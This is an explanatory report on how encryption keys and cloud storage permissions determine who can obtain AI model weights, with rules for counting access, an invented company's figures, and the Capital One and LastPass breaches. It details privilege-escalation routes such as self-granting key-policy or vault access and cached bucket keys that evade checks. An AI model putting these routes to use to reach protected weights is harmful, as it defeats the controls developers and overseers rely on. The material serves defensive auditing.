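# Encryption Keys, Storage Permissions and Who Has Access to AI Model Weights

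## Encrypted weight files, keys and three ways to define access

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers store them in files, which total terabytes for the leading models. Standard security practice is to encrypt these files and keep the decryption keys in a separate device or service with its own permissions.

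That separation makes it harder to say how many people have access to the weights. A storage engineer may be able to copy the encrypted file but not read it. A colleague who manages the keys may be unable to open the storage but able to decide who can decrypt the file. Whether either of them has access depends on how access is defined, so a company's count changes with the definition.

### Why a stolen copy matters

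RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified weights as the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because they hold everything that training produces. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of its layers. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The prices date from 2024, but the gap between the cost of training and the cost of running a model is so wide that later changes barely affect the argument.

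Theft also ends the developer's control over how a model is used. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in May 2025 that compromised weights could let people use its models without any of those protections. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, said in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the safety fine-tuning, the extra training developers do before release to make a model safer.

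A developer cannot undo a leak of model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because it cannot delete files from other people's disks, and each copy can be copied again. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

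Security therefore depends on preventing the first copy, and anyone able to make one could act maliciously, be bribed or have their login stolen. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on a cut to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's own benchmark for resisting insiders and criminal groups recommends limits of 100 people for work through an interface with tightly limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. These limits are recommendations and don't describe any actual company, but they show that one organisation would need a different number for each meaning of access.

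People outside the company also have reasons to want the count. Developers publish policies that match security measures to a model's risks, and a regulator or customer cannot judge such a policy without knowing what its terms cover. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on safeguards, so that one of its security standards no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but an outsider who wanted to know at the time how large a gap the exclusion left would have had to define access to the weights and then find out how many insiders had it.

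### Envelope encryption

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. For a model, the plaintext is the weights, or parameters, in usable form, and the ciphertext is the encrypted weight file. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, encrypts with AES, a standard cipher, using 256-bit keys. There are 2^256 possible keys, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so nobody can find the right one by trying them all.

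The key then needs protection, usually through envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. In the procedure below, W is the plaintext weights, d is the data key and k is the wrapping key.

1. A program obtains a fresh random data key and encrypts the weights with it: C = Encrypt(d, W).
2. The key service encrypts the data key under the wrapping key: E = Encrypt(k, d).
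3. The program erases its plaintext copy of d and stores E beside C. Storing them together is safe, because E is itself ciphertext.
4. To load the model later, a program fetches C and E and sends E to the key service. The service checks that the caller has permission, computes d = Decrypt(k, E) and returns the data key.
5. The program computes W = Decrypt(d, C) in its own memory.

With this arrangement, the developer sends only the data key through the key service, not terabytes of weights. Changing the wrapping key also takes little computation, because the service re-encrypts a few bytes instead of the large file.

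The fourth step creates a weakness because AWS allows a data key to leave the service for use in a local application, although the wrapping key never leaves. A person or program that saves the data key at that point can later decrypt any copy of C without calling the service again. Revoking the caller's permission or changing the wrapping key does not prevent this. The developer would have to encrypt the weights again under a new data key, and the saved key would still open copies of the old file.

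The wrapping key normally sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. A key management service (KMS) holds the wrapping keys, often in HSMs, and decrypts data keys for callers its policy allows. In AWS's version, wrapping keys never leave the HSMs unencrypted, so anyone using one has to call the service. A thief who copied an entire storage system would get C and E but could read neither. RAND includes a key management system in the second of its five security levels, which should stop most opportunistic professional attackers.

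An HSM prevents someone from copying the key out, but an authorised caller can still use the key inside it, and so can an intruder who has taken over that caller's machine. In 2012, Adobe kept the private key for signing its programs in an HSM. Its signatures let other computers verify that a program came from Adobe. Attackers took control of a build server that was authorised to request signatures and obtained valid ones for malicious utilities. They did so through what Adobe called the standard protocol for its own software, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012). Adobe also confirmed that the key had not been extracted from the HSM, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*.

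Adobe's key was for signing rather than decrypting, but the case is a close analogy because a request to decrypt a data key goes through the same kind of check. An intruder on a server that has permission to decrypt would receive the data key, even though the wrapping key never left its hardware.

### Three rights, and the weights in memory

Control over an encrypted weight file comes down to three permissions:

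- The storage read right is permission to fetch the stored weight file.
- The decrypt right is permission to have the key service decrypt the data key.
- The policy-edit right is permission to change who holds the decrypt right.

A person can hold any of these without the others. On AWS, nobody has permission on a key unless a policy or grant explicitly allows it, not even the person who created the key or the root user, the account's most powerful login. An engineer with full access to the storage may therefore have no right to decrypt. Someone with only the decrypt right can use the key service but cannot open the storage that holds the encrypted data key and the file.

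The right to edit a key's policy complicates the definition of access. AWS's *Default key policy*, the documentation on the permissions that a new key starts with, separates key users from key administrators, who can manage a key but cannot encrypt or decrypt with it. The same page warns that because administrators can change the policy, they "can give themselves and others" permissions that the policy does not list. An administrator who tries to decrypt today will therefore fail, but can remove that restriction.

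All three rights concern the file in storage. To run the model, a program must hold plaintext weights in memory, and someone who controls the machine may be able to read them there without any right over the file or the key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read. The hardware can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of what code and configuration it is running. A developer can set the key service to release a key only to environments whose attestation matches an approved one.

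### Three rules for counting

Rule 1 counts everyone who can read the stored file, whether or not they can decrypt it, because someone who lacks the data key today may get it later, perhaps from a careless colleague or an old server that saved it. They could then decrypt any copy they had already made, even if their storage right had since been withdrawn.

Weights are so large that a developer has some chance of noticing them on their way out, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound traffic from the systems that hold them for this reason. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. Someone who already has the ciphertext outside the company needs only the key, which is too small for traffic limits to catch.

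As a general definition, though, rule 1 is both too broad and too narrow. It includes backup operators who have never been able to read any parameters but excludes an administrator who reads plaintext weights from a running server without ever accessing the stored file.

Rule 2 counts only people whose current permissions let them both read the file and decrypt it. It excludes everyone else because, without the data key, the ciphertext reveals little beyond its size, and nobody can use it to run the model, retrain it or recover part of it. Counting the backup operator together with the engineer who loads the model every day would make the total less informative. It would also give a developer no credit for separating keys from files, since doing so would not lower the total. An auditor can apply rule 2 fairly easily by comparing the list of people who have the storage read right with the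 list of those who have the decrypt right, and counting the names on both.

The weakness of rule 2 is that it counts only people who have access now. It leaves out a key administrator who also has the storage read right, although that person may gain access within hours without a new appointment or a break-in.

Rule 3 therefore counts anyone who can obtain plaintext weights, including by changing a permission or by reading memory. Permissions can change in minutes, and a theft needs them to be in the right state only once. As a formula:

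**access = (can get the file AND can get it decrypted) OR can read plaintext**

Here "can" includes rights that a person can grant to themselves. This report introduces the formula to compare cases, and it is not a legal or industry definition. The first half covers the encrypted file, including any copy someone made earlier and kept. The second half covers memory and any unencrypted copy outside the main store. RAND warned that researchers may copy weights to other servers where nobody tracks them, and Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

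Rule 3 covers only what a person can do alone with the permissions and machines already under their control. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and armed break-in. If "can" covered all of them, many of the world's intelligence services would count as having access.

Approval procedures also affect who counts as having access. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation for weight access among its controls. If changing the key policy also requires a second person's consent, and there is no way around this requirement, an administrator cannot single-handedly grant the decrypt right and so does not count. The administrator still counts if the second approval is needed only to read the weights and one person can change the policy.

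The following table shows the results of the rules for people with different holdings, assuming they cannot grant themselves anything beyond what their row states.

| What the person has | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage read right only | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Decrypt right only | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Storage read right and decrypt right | Counts | Counts | Counts |
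| Storage read right and policy-edit right | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Policy-edit right only | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Control of a server whose memory exposes plaintext weights, with no right over the file or key | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Rules 1 and 3 each include everyone counted under rule 2, so rule 2 never gives a higher count than either. Whether rule 1 or rule 3 gives the higher count depends on the company. A company with many backup operators and few powerful administrators will report more people under rule 1. One that tightly restricts access to its file storage but runs the model on servers with many administrators may report more under rule 3.

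The row for the policy-edit right alone needs careful reading, because many administrators who can edit key policies can also edit storage permissions. Those administrators count under rule 3 because they can obtain both halves of the first bracket. An administrator who can edit only key policies does not count, but can grant the decrypt right to a colleague who has the file. Neither has access alone under rule 3, but together they can read the weights. A count of individuals misses every such pair, so a developer worried about collusion has to count the pairs separately.

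## Weights in a cloud storage bucket with a cloud key service

AWS's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. It checks permissions separately from AWS's key service, KMS. The permission to read a stored file is s3:GetObject, and the permission to decrypt is kms:Decrypt.

Whether a person needs both rights to obtain plaintext weights depends on who encrypts the file, who manages the wrapping key, and which cloud provider is used. Google and Microsoft handle the key check differently from AWS, even though their settings have almost the same name.

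### One read request on AWS

Suppose an engineer requests a weight file that S3 encrypted on arrival, using a wrapping key that the developer controls. This is server-side encryption, in which the storage service does both the encrypting and the decrypting. AWS documents the exchange between S3 and KMS, and a full read goes as follows:

1. The engineer's program asks S3 for the file over an encrypted connection and signs the request with the engineer's credentials.
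2. S3 checks that the engineer has the storage read right. If the engineer belongs to a different AWS account from the bucket, AWS also requires the bucket's own policy to allow the read.
3. S3 takes the encrypted data key, which it stores alongside the file, and sends it to KMS for decryption.
4. KMS checks that the engineer has the decrypt right on the wrapping key. S3 makes the call, but it does so on the engineer's behalf and needs the engineer's permission.
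5. KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to S3.
6. S3 decrypts the file, removes the data key from its memory as soon as possible and sends the plaintext weights to the engineer.

S3 also attaches a label, called an encryption context, to the request. By default, the label is the file's full name in AWS, and decryption fails unless it matches the label S3 used when it encrypted the file. A developer can write this label into its permissions so that an engineer can decrypt one model but not another in the same bucket.

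In this arrangement the engineer never receives the data key, so cannot save it for later. This removes one weakness of envelope encryption, although an engineer who has already downloaded the plaintext has little need for the key.

If a colleague has only the storage read right, the request fails at the key check and S3 returns an error instead of the ciphertext. This weakens the main argument for rule 1, because the colleague cannot use an ordinary read to copy the encrypted file and wait for the key.

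### Provider-managed keys and encryption before upload

Developers get both checks only if they set them up. Since 5 January 2023, AWS has by default encrypted every new upload to S3 with keys that S3 manages. Under this default, the developer writes no key policy and readers need no KMS permission. S3 decrypts the file for anyone who passes the storage check, so permission to read the file from storage is enough to get the plaintext weights.

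The default encryption still protects against someone who steals a disk from an AWS data centre, but it adds no limit on which employees can read the weights. A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that it encrypts all its stored weights with a 256-bit cipher, even though every backup operator with the storage read right could download them in usable form.

AWS has an intermediate option that is easy to choose by accident. If a developer selects KMS encryption but does not name a key, AWS creates one in the developer's account and manages it. The developer can audit its use but cannot edit its policy. To decide who may decrypt, the developer has to create a customer-managed key.

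The developer can also use client-side encryption, running the envelope procedure in its own program and uploading only the ciphertext. S3 then returns that ciphertext to anyone with permission to read from storage, but they must call KMS separately to get the weights.

Client-side encryption keeps plaintext weights out of the storage service, but it also lets everyone with the storage read right download the ciphertext and gives every authorised reader a data key that they could save. Developers who mainly distrust the storage provider will prefer client-side encryption, while those who mainly worry about their own staff may be better off letting S3 decrypt the weights. If they also run the model on the provider's servers, the plaintext will be in those servers' memory either way.

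### Who controls the key policy

A customer-managed key is only as restrictive as the rules on changing its policy. AWS lists the permissions that let key administrators give themselves the right to decrypt. One lets them replace the key policy, and another lets them create a grant, a separate permission attached to the key that allows a named user or program to perform certain operations. Grants do not appear in the key policy, so an auditor who reads only the policy will miss them.

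Ordinary key users can create grants too, but the default policy limits them to grants for AWS services that act on their behalf, so they cannot use this permission to give a colleague decrypt access.

Editing a key's tags is a less obvious way to change who can use it. Companies can tag keys and write permissions that refer to the tags, for example by letting a research team use every key tagged "research". Someone who can edit tags could then add that tag to the key for the company's most valuable model, which would let the whole team decrypt with that key. AWS warns that people who manage tags and aliases (alternative names for keys) can control access this way.

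The first statement in the default policy grants the broadest power. It gives the AWS account that owns the key full access and lets the account's administrators grant permissions through Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's general permission system. When a program creates a key without specifying a policy, this statement is the entire policy. Although it names no individual, anyone who can freely write IAM policies in that account can give themselves permission to decrypt.

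To list everyone with access to a key, an auditor has to examine the IAM policies as well as the key policy, as AWS's *Examining the key policy* tells customers to do. If the key policy names a second AWS account, that account's administrators, rather than the developer, decide which of its users get access to the key.

The same statement gives the root user a right over the key that it would otherwise lack. AWS recommends keeping the statement because, if a policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, no one can manage the key. The customer would then have to ask AWS Support to restore access, which implies that AWS can restore control of a key whose policy no longer gives anyone access.

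Developers can narrow this access. AWS publishes a version of the key policy in which the opening statement applies only to the root user, so IAM administrators can no longer use that statement to grant access to the key. The key administrators named in the policy can still rewrite it.

A developer can also put the key and the bucket in different accounts. According to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, a caller from another account needs an IAM permission in their own account as well as permission from the key's account. An administrator of the storage account could then give themselves an IAM permission for the key, but it would have no effect until someone in the key's account also granted them access.

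Large companies usually group their accounts under one organisation, and the people who administer it can often take on an administrator's role in any account. Keeping the key and the bucket in separate accounts does not stop these people from reading the weights, because they can act in both accounts.

### An administrator edits the policy and decrypts the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an example of how an attacker could use these powers. The attacker takes over the AWS administrator account of a company that owns a model, finds the encrypted weights in an S3 bucket, and identifies the KMS key that protects them. The attacker then gains decryption access with a simple edit to the policy, and KMS decrypts the weights.

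The attacker never breaks the cipher or learns the wrapping key. The paper explains that with a key service, decryption requires "having authorization in the KMS API policy" rather than knowing the key. It presents this as an advantage, and it is one when an employee leaves, because the company can withdraw a permission but cannot make someone forget a key. The disadvantage is that an administrator can create a permission in seconds, whereas nobody can guess a 256-bit key.

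Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone who can edit the decryption policy can technically decrypt the weights. The example is hypothetical, but each step uses an ordinary permission that AWS documents. The administrator counts under rule 3 because the same account can also reach the file.

The paper extends the argument to the cloud provider, saying that a provider "essentially has access" to a key service it runs. The provider could bypass the security policies and use the service to decrypt weights, though the paper reports no case of this. An HSM does not fully remove the risk, because the provider's systems control which requests reach the hardware. A developer that counts its own staff under rule 3 has no comparable figure for the provider's staff and must rely on the provider's assurances and outside audits.

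For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. The nearest equivalent in KMS is to disable the wrapping key between loads. That would stop an intruder who has stolen an engineer's decrypt permission, but not a key administrator, because AWS's default policy lets administrators re-enable the key.

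### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud also offers customer-managed keys for stored files, but it checks a different account's permission to use the key. Google divides a customer's resources into projects, and each project has a service agent, an account that belongs to the storage service. The customer gives this agent permission to use the wrapping key. According to Google Cloud, when someone with the storage read right requests a file, the agent decrypts it automatically and the person accesses it as usual.

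On Google Cloud, a reader doesn't need permission to decrypt the weights. A developer that moved its weights from AWS to Google and used customer-managed keys on both would go from two permission checks on each reader to one. The developer could still disable the key, which makes every read fail, or destroy it, which makes the files permanently unreadable, but it couldn't use the key to block some readers and not others.

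Applying rule 2 by comparing lists of permissions can therefore mislead. Google Cloud recommends that only the service account be authorised to encrypt and decrypt with such a key. An auditor who compared the people with the storage read right against those with the decrypt right would find nobody on both lists and report that nobody had access, when everyone on the storage list could read the weights. The auditor has to find out whose permission the system checks when it decrypts.

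Microsoft's Azure cloud works similarly. A storage account has its own identity, and Microsoft says Azure Storage uses it to request that the key service unwrap the account's encryption key. The person reading the file does not need permission on the wrapping key.

Both companies also try to separate the people who manage keys from those who use them. Google Cloud advises customers not to give anyone the Owner role, because it combines administrative and cryptographic permissions. For stricter separation, it describes keeping keys in a dedicated project run by a central security team that has no access to the projects holding the data. Its monitoring tools can flag anyone who has both kinds of permission on the same key.

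Google's narrower administrator role has the same gap as AWS's. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service roles and permissions* describes the Cloud KMS Admin role as excluding cryptographic operations, but the role has every permission in the key management group, including permission to set who may use a key.

The best-documented case of this kind involves Azure's key service, Key Vault, which has two permission systems. The older one uses access policies, which are lists attached to each vault, and the newer one, role-based access control (RBAC), assigns roles across all of Azure. Microsoft's documentation said that a role called Key Vault Contributor could manage vaults but did "not allow you to access secrets, keys, or certificates".

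Datadog's *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024) tested that statement. The security company gave a test user the Contributor role on a vault that used access policies and confirmed that the user could not read its contents. But the user could edit the policies, and after adding themselves to one with full permissions, they could read and change everything in the vault.

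Datadog reported the problem on 25 October 2024, and six days later Microsoft added a warning to its documentation. On 11 November Microsoft replied that the behaviour "is not a vulnerability", because Key Vault Contributors can manage access policies. The two companies agreed about what the role could do but differed over whether a person who can give themselves access counts as already having it, which is also the difference between rules 2 and 3. A customer relying on Microsoft's original description of the role would have left these people out of the count.

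If Azure Storage encrypts the weights, a Contributor who grants themselves permission on the wrapping key still needs the wrapped account key, which Azure Storage holds. This permission is most useful when the developer encrypted the weights before upload, because a Contributor who can also read the storage can then fetch both the ciphertext and the encrypted data key.

Microsoft now recommends RBAC, which it says restricts permission management to the Owner and User Access Administrator roles. It also lists a more specialised role, Key Vault Data Access Administrator, whose holders can assign roles for using keys. Under RBAC, some people can therefore still change permissions, but they are fewer and easier to identify.

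Microsoft made RBAC the default for vaults that customers create with version 2026-02-01 or later of its management interface. Existing vaults keep their current system unless the customer changes it, so a developer with an older vault has to check which system applies before counting the people who have access.

### Cached keys and decryption logs

On AWS, a cost-saving feature lets S3 serve some file reads without a new key check. S3 normally calls KMS every time someone reads a file encrypted under a KMS key, and AWS charges for those calls. If a developer turns on S3 Bucket Keys, S3 instead obtains a key for the whole bucket and uses it for a limited time to handle the data keys of individual files. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent.

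While S3 holds the bucket-level key, requests that use it don't call KMS, so KMS doesn't check them against the key policy. If a developer withdraws an engineer's decrypt permission in KMS, the engineer may still be able to read the weights until the cached key expires. Withdrawing the engineer's storage read permission is safer, because S3 still checks that permission itself.

S3 fetches the bucket-level key at least once for each requester, so each requester's first read should involve a key check. Several people can count as one requester if they use the same role, which is a set of permissions that more than one person can take on. AWS lets separate sessions share a cached key if they come from the same role with matching restrictions. If ten engineers work through one role, the first to read a file may trigger the only key check for all ten.

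Bucket Keys also prevent a developer from limiting an engineer to one model. The encryption context becomes the bucket's name instead of the file's, so permissions that refer to individual files stop working. Once the developer rewrites them for the bucket, permission to decrypt one file in it covers every file there that uses Bucket Keys under the same wrapping key. AWS built the feature for workloads with millions or billions of files. A store of model weights will usually hold far fewer, so its owner loses little by leaving the feature off.

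The Bucket Keys setting also determines how useful the logs are. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records calls to KMS, and AWS says customers can search the records by user name and type of operation. Each read normally leaves a decryption record that includes the file's name, but with Bucket Keys on, there are fewer records and they include only the bucket's name. An investigator could see that someone used the key for a bucket holding twelve models and still not know which model they read.

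A complete key log records that KMS decrypted a data key, but not what the recipient did next. With client-side encryption, a person who saved the data key can decrypt copies of the file on their own computer without creating another log entry. On Google Cloud and Azure, the storage service sends the request to the key service under its own identity, so the developer needs the storage logs to find out who asked for the file.

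Logs also do not reduce the number of people with access under any of the three rules. If an administrator grants themselves the decrypt right, reads the weights and then restores the old policy, the logs will record the changes, but a copy of the weights may be outside the company by the time a colleague reviews the logs.

### Keys outside the cloud

A customer who does not want the provider to hold the wrapping key can keep it elsewhere. With an AWS external key store, the wrapping key stays in a key manager that the customer controls outside AWS, and KMS forwards each request to that manager. Google Cloud's equivalent is Cloud External Key Manager.

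An external key store lets the developer cut off the cloud's access to the key without the provider's cooperation, by shutting down the key manager. Any system that still has a data key can keep using it, though, and S3 Bucket Keys also work with external key stores, so some reads could continue for a short time. AWS makes the customer responsible for the key's availability and durability, so a developer that lost its only copy of the key would also lose the stored weights.

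Even with an external key, the provider still handles plaintext if S3 does the decrypting. The outside manager unwraps the data key, and S3 receives it and decrypts the weights on its own servers. To keep plaintext out of the storage service, the developer would have to combine the external key with encryption before upload.

Using an outside key manager does not automatically reduce the number of employees with access. KMS still applies its own key policy before it forwards a request, and if administrators edit that policy to give themselves access, KMS will forward their requests too. The number falls only if the outside manager has a separate list of approved callers and refuses everyone else, which it can do because AWS sends the caller's identity with the request.

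Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that running the key service on the developer's own host eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. This is true for an attacker who controls only the cloud account. That key service will also have administrators, and any of them who can fetch the file should be counted among the people with access to the weights.

### Counting the people at an invented company

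A hypothetical AI developer encrypts its weights before uploading them to S3 and keeps the wrapping key in KMS. At this developer, 400 people can read the stored files, including researchers, storage engineers and backup operators. The key can be used to decrypt by 25 people, made up of 20 of those 400 and 5 others who work only on the key service. Another 6 of the 400 cannot decrypt but can edit the key policy. Four organisation administrators outside these groups currently have none of these rights but can grant themselves all of them.

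| Group | People | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage read right only | 374 | 374 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage read right and decrypt right | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Storage read right and policy-edit right | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Decrypt right only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisation administrators | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 409 | 400 | 20 | 30 |

The company could honestly report that 400, 20 or 30 people have access. The figure of 30 leaves out anyone who can read plaintext weights from a server's memory. Rule 3 counts 10 people whom rule 2 leaves out. Of these, the organisation administrators are the easiest to overlook, because their names appear on neither the storage list nor the key list.

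The same people produce different totals if the company changes its encryption settings:

| Arrangement | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption before upload, wrapping key in KMS | 400 | 20 | 30 |
| AWS encrypts, customer-managed key | 400 | 20 | 30 |
| AWS encrypts, default S3-managed keys | 400 | 400 | 404 |
| Google Cloud or Azure encrypts, customer-managed key | 400 | 400 | 404 |

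Rule 1 counts everyone with the storage read right, so it gives 400 for every arrangement and does not distinguish between the first two. All 400 people can copy the ciphertext when the company encrypts before upload, but 380 of them get an error message when AWS encrypts under a customer-managed key.

The first two arrangements also differ in how easily two people could combine their access to read the weights. With encryption before upload, any of the 374 people who have only the storage read right could send the encrypted data key to any of the 5 who have only the decrypt right and get the plaintext key back. That makes 374 × 5 = 1,870 pairs who could read the weights together but not alone. When AWS does the encrypting, the same person has to pass both checks in a single request, so these pairs could not read the weights unless one lent the other a login.

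The company could reduce its rule 3 count without stopping anyone from doing their daily work. If the 6 policy editors needed a second person's approval for every change, with no way around it, the total would fall to 24. An external key manager with its own list of approved roles would also exclude the 6, but probably not the 4 organisation administrators, who could take on an approved role and have the key manager accept their requests. The company would have to require a second approval for the organisation administrators as well to bring the total down to the 20 people who can already decrypt the weights.

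## The Capital One and LastPass breaches

The counting rules can be tested against two real thefts of data from AWS storage, neither of which involved model weights. In 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications from the American bank Capital One, and in 2022 an intruder copied backups of customer data from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. Both companies had encrypted the data, and public documents describe in some detail how the intruders were able to read it.

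### Capital One: one role that could fetch and decrypt

The Capital One intruder, Paige Thompson, was a former AWS engineer, but she got in through a badly configured firewall rather than an employee's login. The FBI agent on the case, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, described three commands that investigators found in a file posted under her name:

1. The first command passed through the firewall to a Capital One server and obtained the credentials of a role with "WAF-Role" in its name.
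2. The second used that role to list the bank's storage buckets, of which there were more than 700.
3. The third copied data from every bucket that the role had permission to read.

WAF usually stands for web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website, so the role seems to have belonged to security software rather than a person.

Capital One (2019) said that it encrypted its data as standard, but that the unauthorised access "also enabled the decrypting of data". Neither the bank nor Martini named the key permission involved. The bank may have controlled the wrapping key and given the role permission to decrypt, or it may have let S3 manage the keys, in which case permission to read the storage was enough. None of the three commands changes a permission, which suggests that the role could already decrypt when Thompson obtained it.

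Customers who sued the bank and AWS made the broader claim that a role's credentials automatically decrypt any data the role is allowed to read, according to *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*. This allegation is not a court finding, and it isn't true of a role that lacks permission to decrypt with a customer-managed key. But it does describe the result at Capital One, where encryption was no extra obstacle to someone who had stolen the role's credentials.

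The Capital One breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. *USA v. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), an appeals court ruling on Thompson's sentence, ranked it as the second largest American data breach at the time. The stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes, along with about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. The bank says the government believes it recovered the data and found no evidence that anyone used it for fraud or shared it.

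Capital One had replaced most Social Security numbers and account numbers with tokens, which are cryptographically generated substitutes, using different keys from the ones that encrypted the files. The role could decrypt the files but had no access to this second set of keys, so the tokenized fields stayed unreadable. The bank said that over 99 percent of Social Security numbers were not compromised.

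A developer cannot copy this method directly, because a program that runs a model must be able to decrypt all of its weights. The developer can at least deny decrypt permission to every role that has no reason to load the model, such as a firewall's role.

The stolen role has access under rule 2 because it could both read and decrypt. An auditor who counted only employees would have missed it. At the invented company in the previous section, the program that loads the model needs its own role with both rights. Anyone who administers a server running that program may be able to use that role to fetch and decrypt the weights, even if they have no rights to the file or the key themselves. Those administrators count under rule 3, but the company's figure of 30 does not include them.

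### LastPass: an encrypted key without the means to open it

LastPass keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. The customer's device derives the vault's key from a master password, which LastPass never receives. In 2022 the company stored backups of its customer database, including the vaults, in S3 buckets and encrypted those backups with a key of its own. The backed-up vaults therefore had two layers of encryption, and only the customer could open the inner one.

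The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the fullest account of the theft in its *Penalty Notice* (2025), which fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283 and describes two intrusions. In the first, in August 2022, an attacker took over a software developer's company laptop and reached the systems where LastPass wrote its code. LastPass's chief executive, Toubba, told customers in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (2023) that the attacker took 14 of 200 source code repositories, internal documents and some of the company's credentials.

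Those repositories contained the key to the backups, but only in encrypted form. To download readable backups, the attacker needed three things that LastPass kept in different places:

| What the attacker needed | Where the attacker found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The backup key, in encrypted form | Source code repository | First intrusion |
| The key that decrypts the backup key | A senior engineer's work vault | Second intrusion |
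| An AWS access key for the storage | The same engineer's vault | Second intrusion |

The backup key served as a data key, and the key that decrypted it served as a wrapping key. The AWS access key granted read access to the storage. After the first intrusion, the attacker had the encrypted data key but not the wrapping key needed to decrypt it.

LastPass judged the risk the same way. Between 16 and 18 August it replaced its AWS access keys, although the attacker had not found them in the repositories. It left the backup key in place because it believed the stolen copy was safely encrypted. By then the attacker had already broken into the home computer of an engineer who could decrypt that copy. On 20 August the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which included a working AWS access key.

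If LastPass had created a new backup key and re-encrypted the backups with it, the attacker's stolen copy of the old key would have been useless. The attacker would then have had to find the new key, probably by breaking into the rebuilt code systems. LastPass treated the encrypted key as if it were still secret, but after the theft its secrecy depended entirely on a handful of people's passwords.

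### Four engineers and one home computer

The reported number of engineers, four, is correct. The ICO found that the key for decrypting the backup key was in the work vaults of four senior employees, and Computer Weekly quoted LastPass as saying that the attacker "targeted one of the four DevOps engineers" with access to the decryption keys. DevOps engineers run the systems a company uses to build and operate its software.

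More than four people may have been able to obtain the key, however. LastPass also kept the decryption keys in a system that coordinated its backups, according to My TechDecisions, which relayed the company's notice. Anyone able to take keys out of that system would also have been a useful target, and the published accounts do not say how many such people there were. As at Capital One, a list of people with a key leaves out the machines that hold it and whoever runs them.

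The attacker targeted the engineers. One of them opened his work vault on a home computer that also ran Plex, a media streaming program, in a version with a known security flaw. The attacker exploited the flaw on 12 August and installed a keylogger, which recorded the engineer's master password as he typed it.

Two of LastPass's practices made that password more useful to the attacker. The company let staff open work vaults on personal devices, and it encouraged them to link their work and personal accounts so that one master password opened both. LastPass required a second login step, but the attacker got around it with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted. The ICO based the fine on those two practices.

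Keeping the decryption key away from the code reduced the number of useful targets. An attacker could have stolen the encrypted backup key from any developer with access to the repositories, but only four of the engineers had access to the key that decrypted it. This also made those four much more valuable to an attacker. Toubba wrote that information stolen in the first intrusion helped to identify targets for the second. His account is the main evidence for this. The ICO says it has no proof that a single attacker was behind both intrusions, but whoever carried out the second had the encrypted key from the first.

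A short list of key holders is still useful, mainly because a company can protect four people far more strictly than its whole staff. LastPass did not give its four key holders this stricter protection. The ICO said that banning personal devices would have been appropriate at least for employees with such credentials, but acknowledged that this would not have removed the risk, since the first intrusion had started on a company laptop.

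LastPass's wrapping key was also easier to steal than one in an HSM, because the engineer had a copy of it in his vault. With a key service, LastPass could have blocked further decryption requests by withdrawing the engineer's permission, but only if it had noticed the intrusion in time. According to AWS's logs, the copying lasted from 19 August to 22 September. The first alert about the second intrusion came on 15 October, 23 days after the copying ended, and didn't reach LastPass's security team until 2 November because of confusion over who should deal with it.

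### What the attacker could read in 2022

The attacker used all three items to remove the outer layer of encryption from the backups. This exposed the email and IP addresses of 1,631,410 of LastPass's UK customers, and the names, phone numbers or home addresses of smaller numbers. The attacker also took vault data belonging to 1,216,107 of the UK customers. The passwords and notes in those vaults were still encrypted under the customers' own keys, but the addresses of the websites they used were not.

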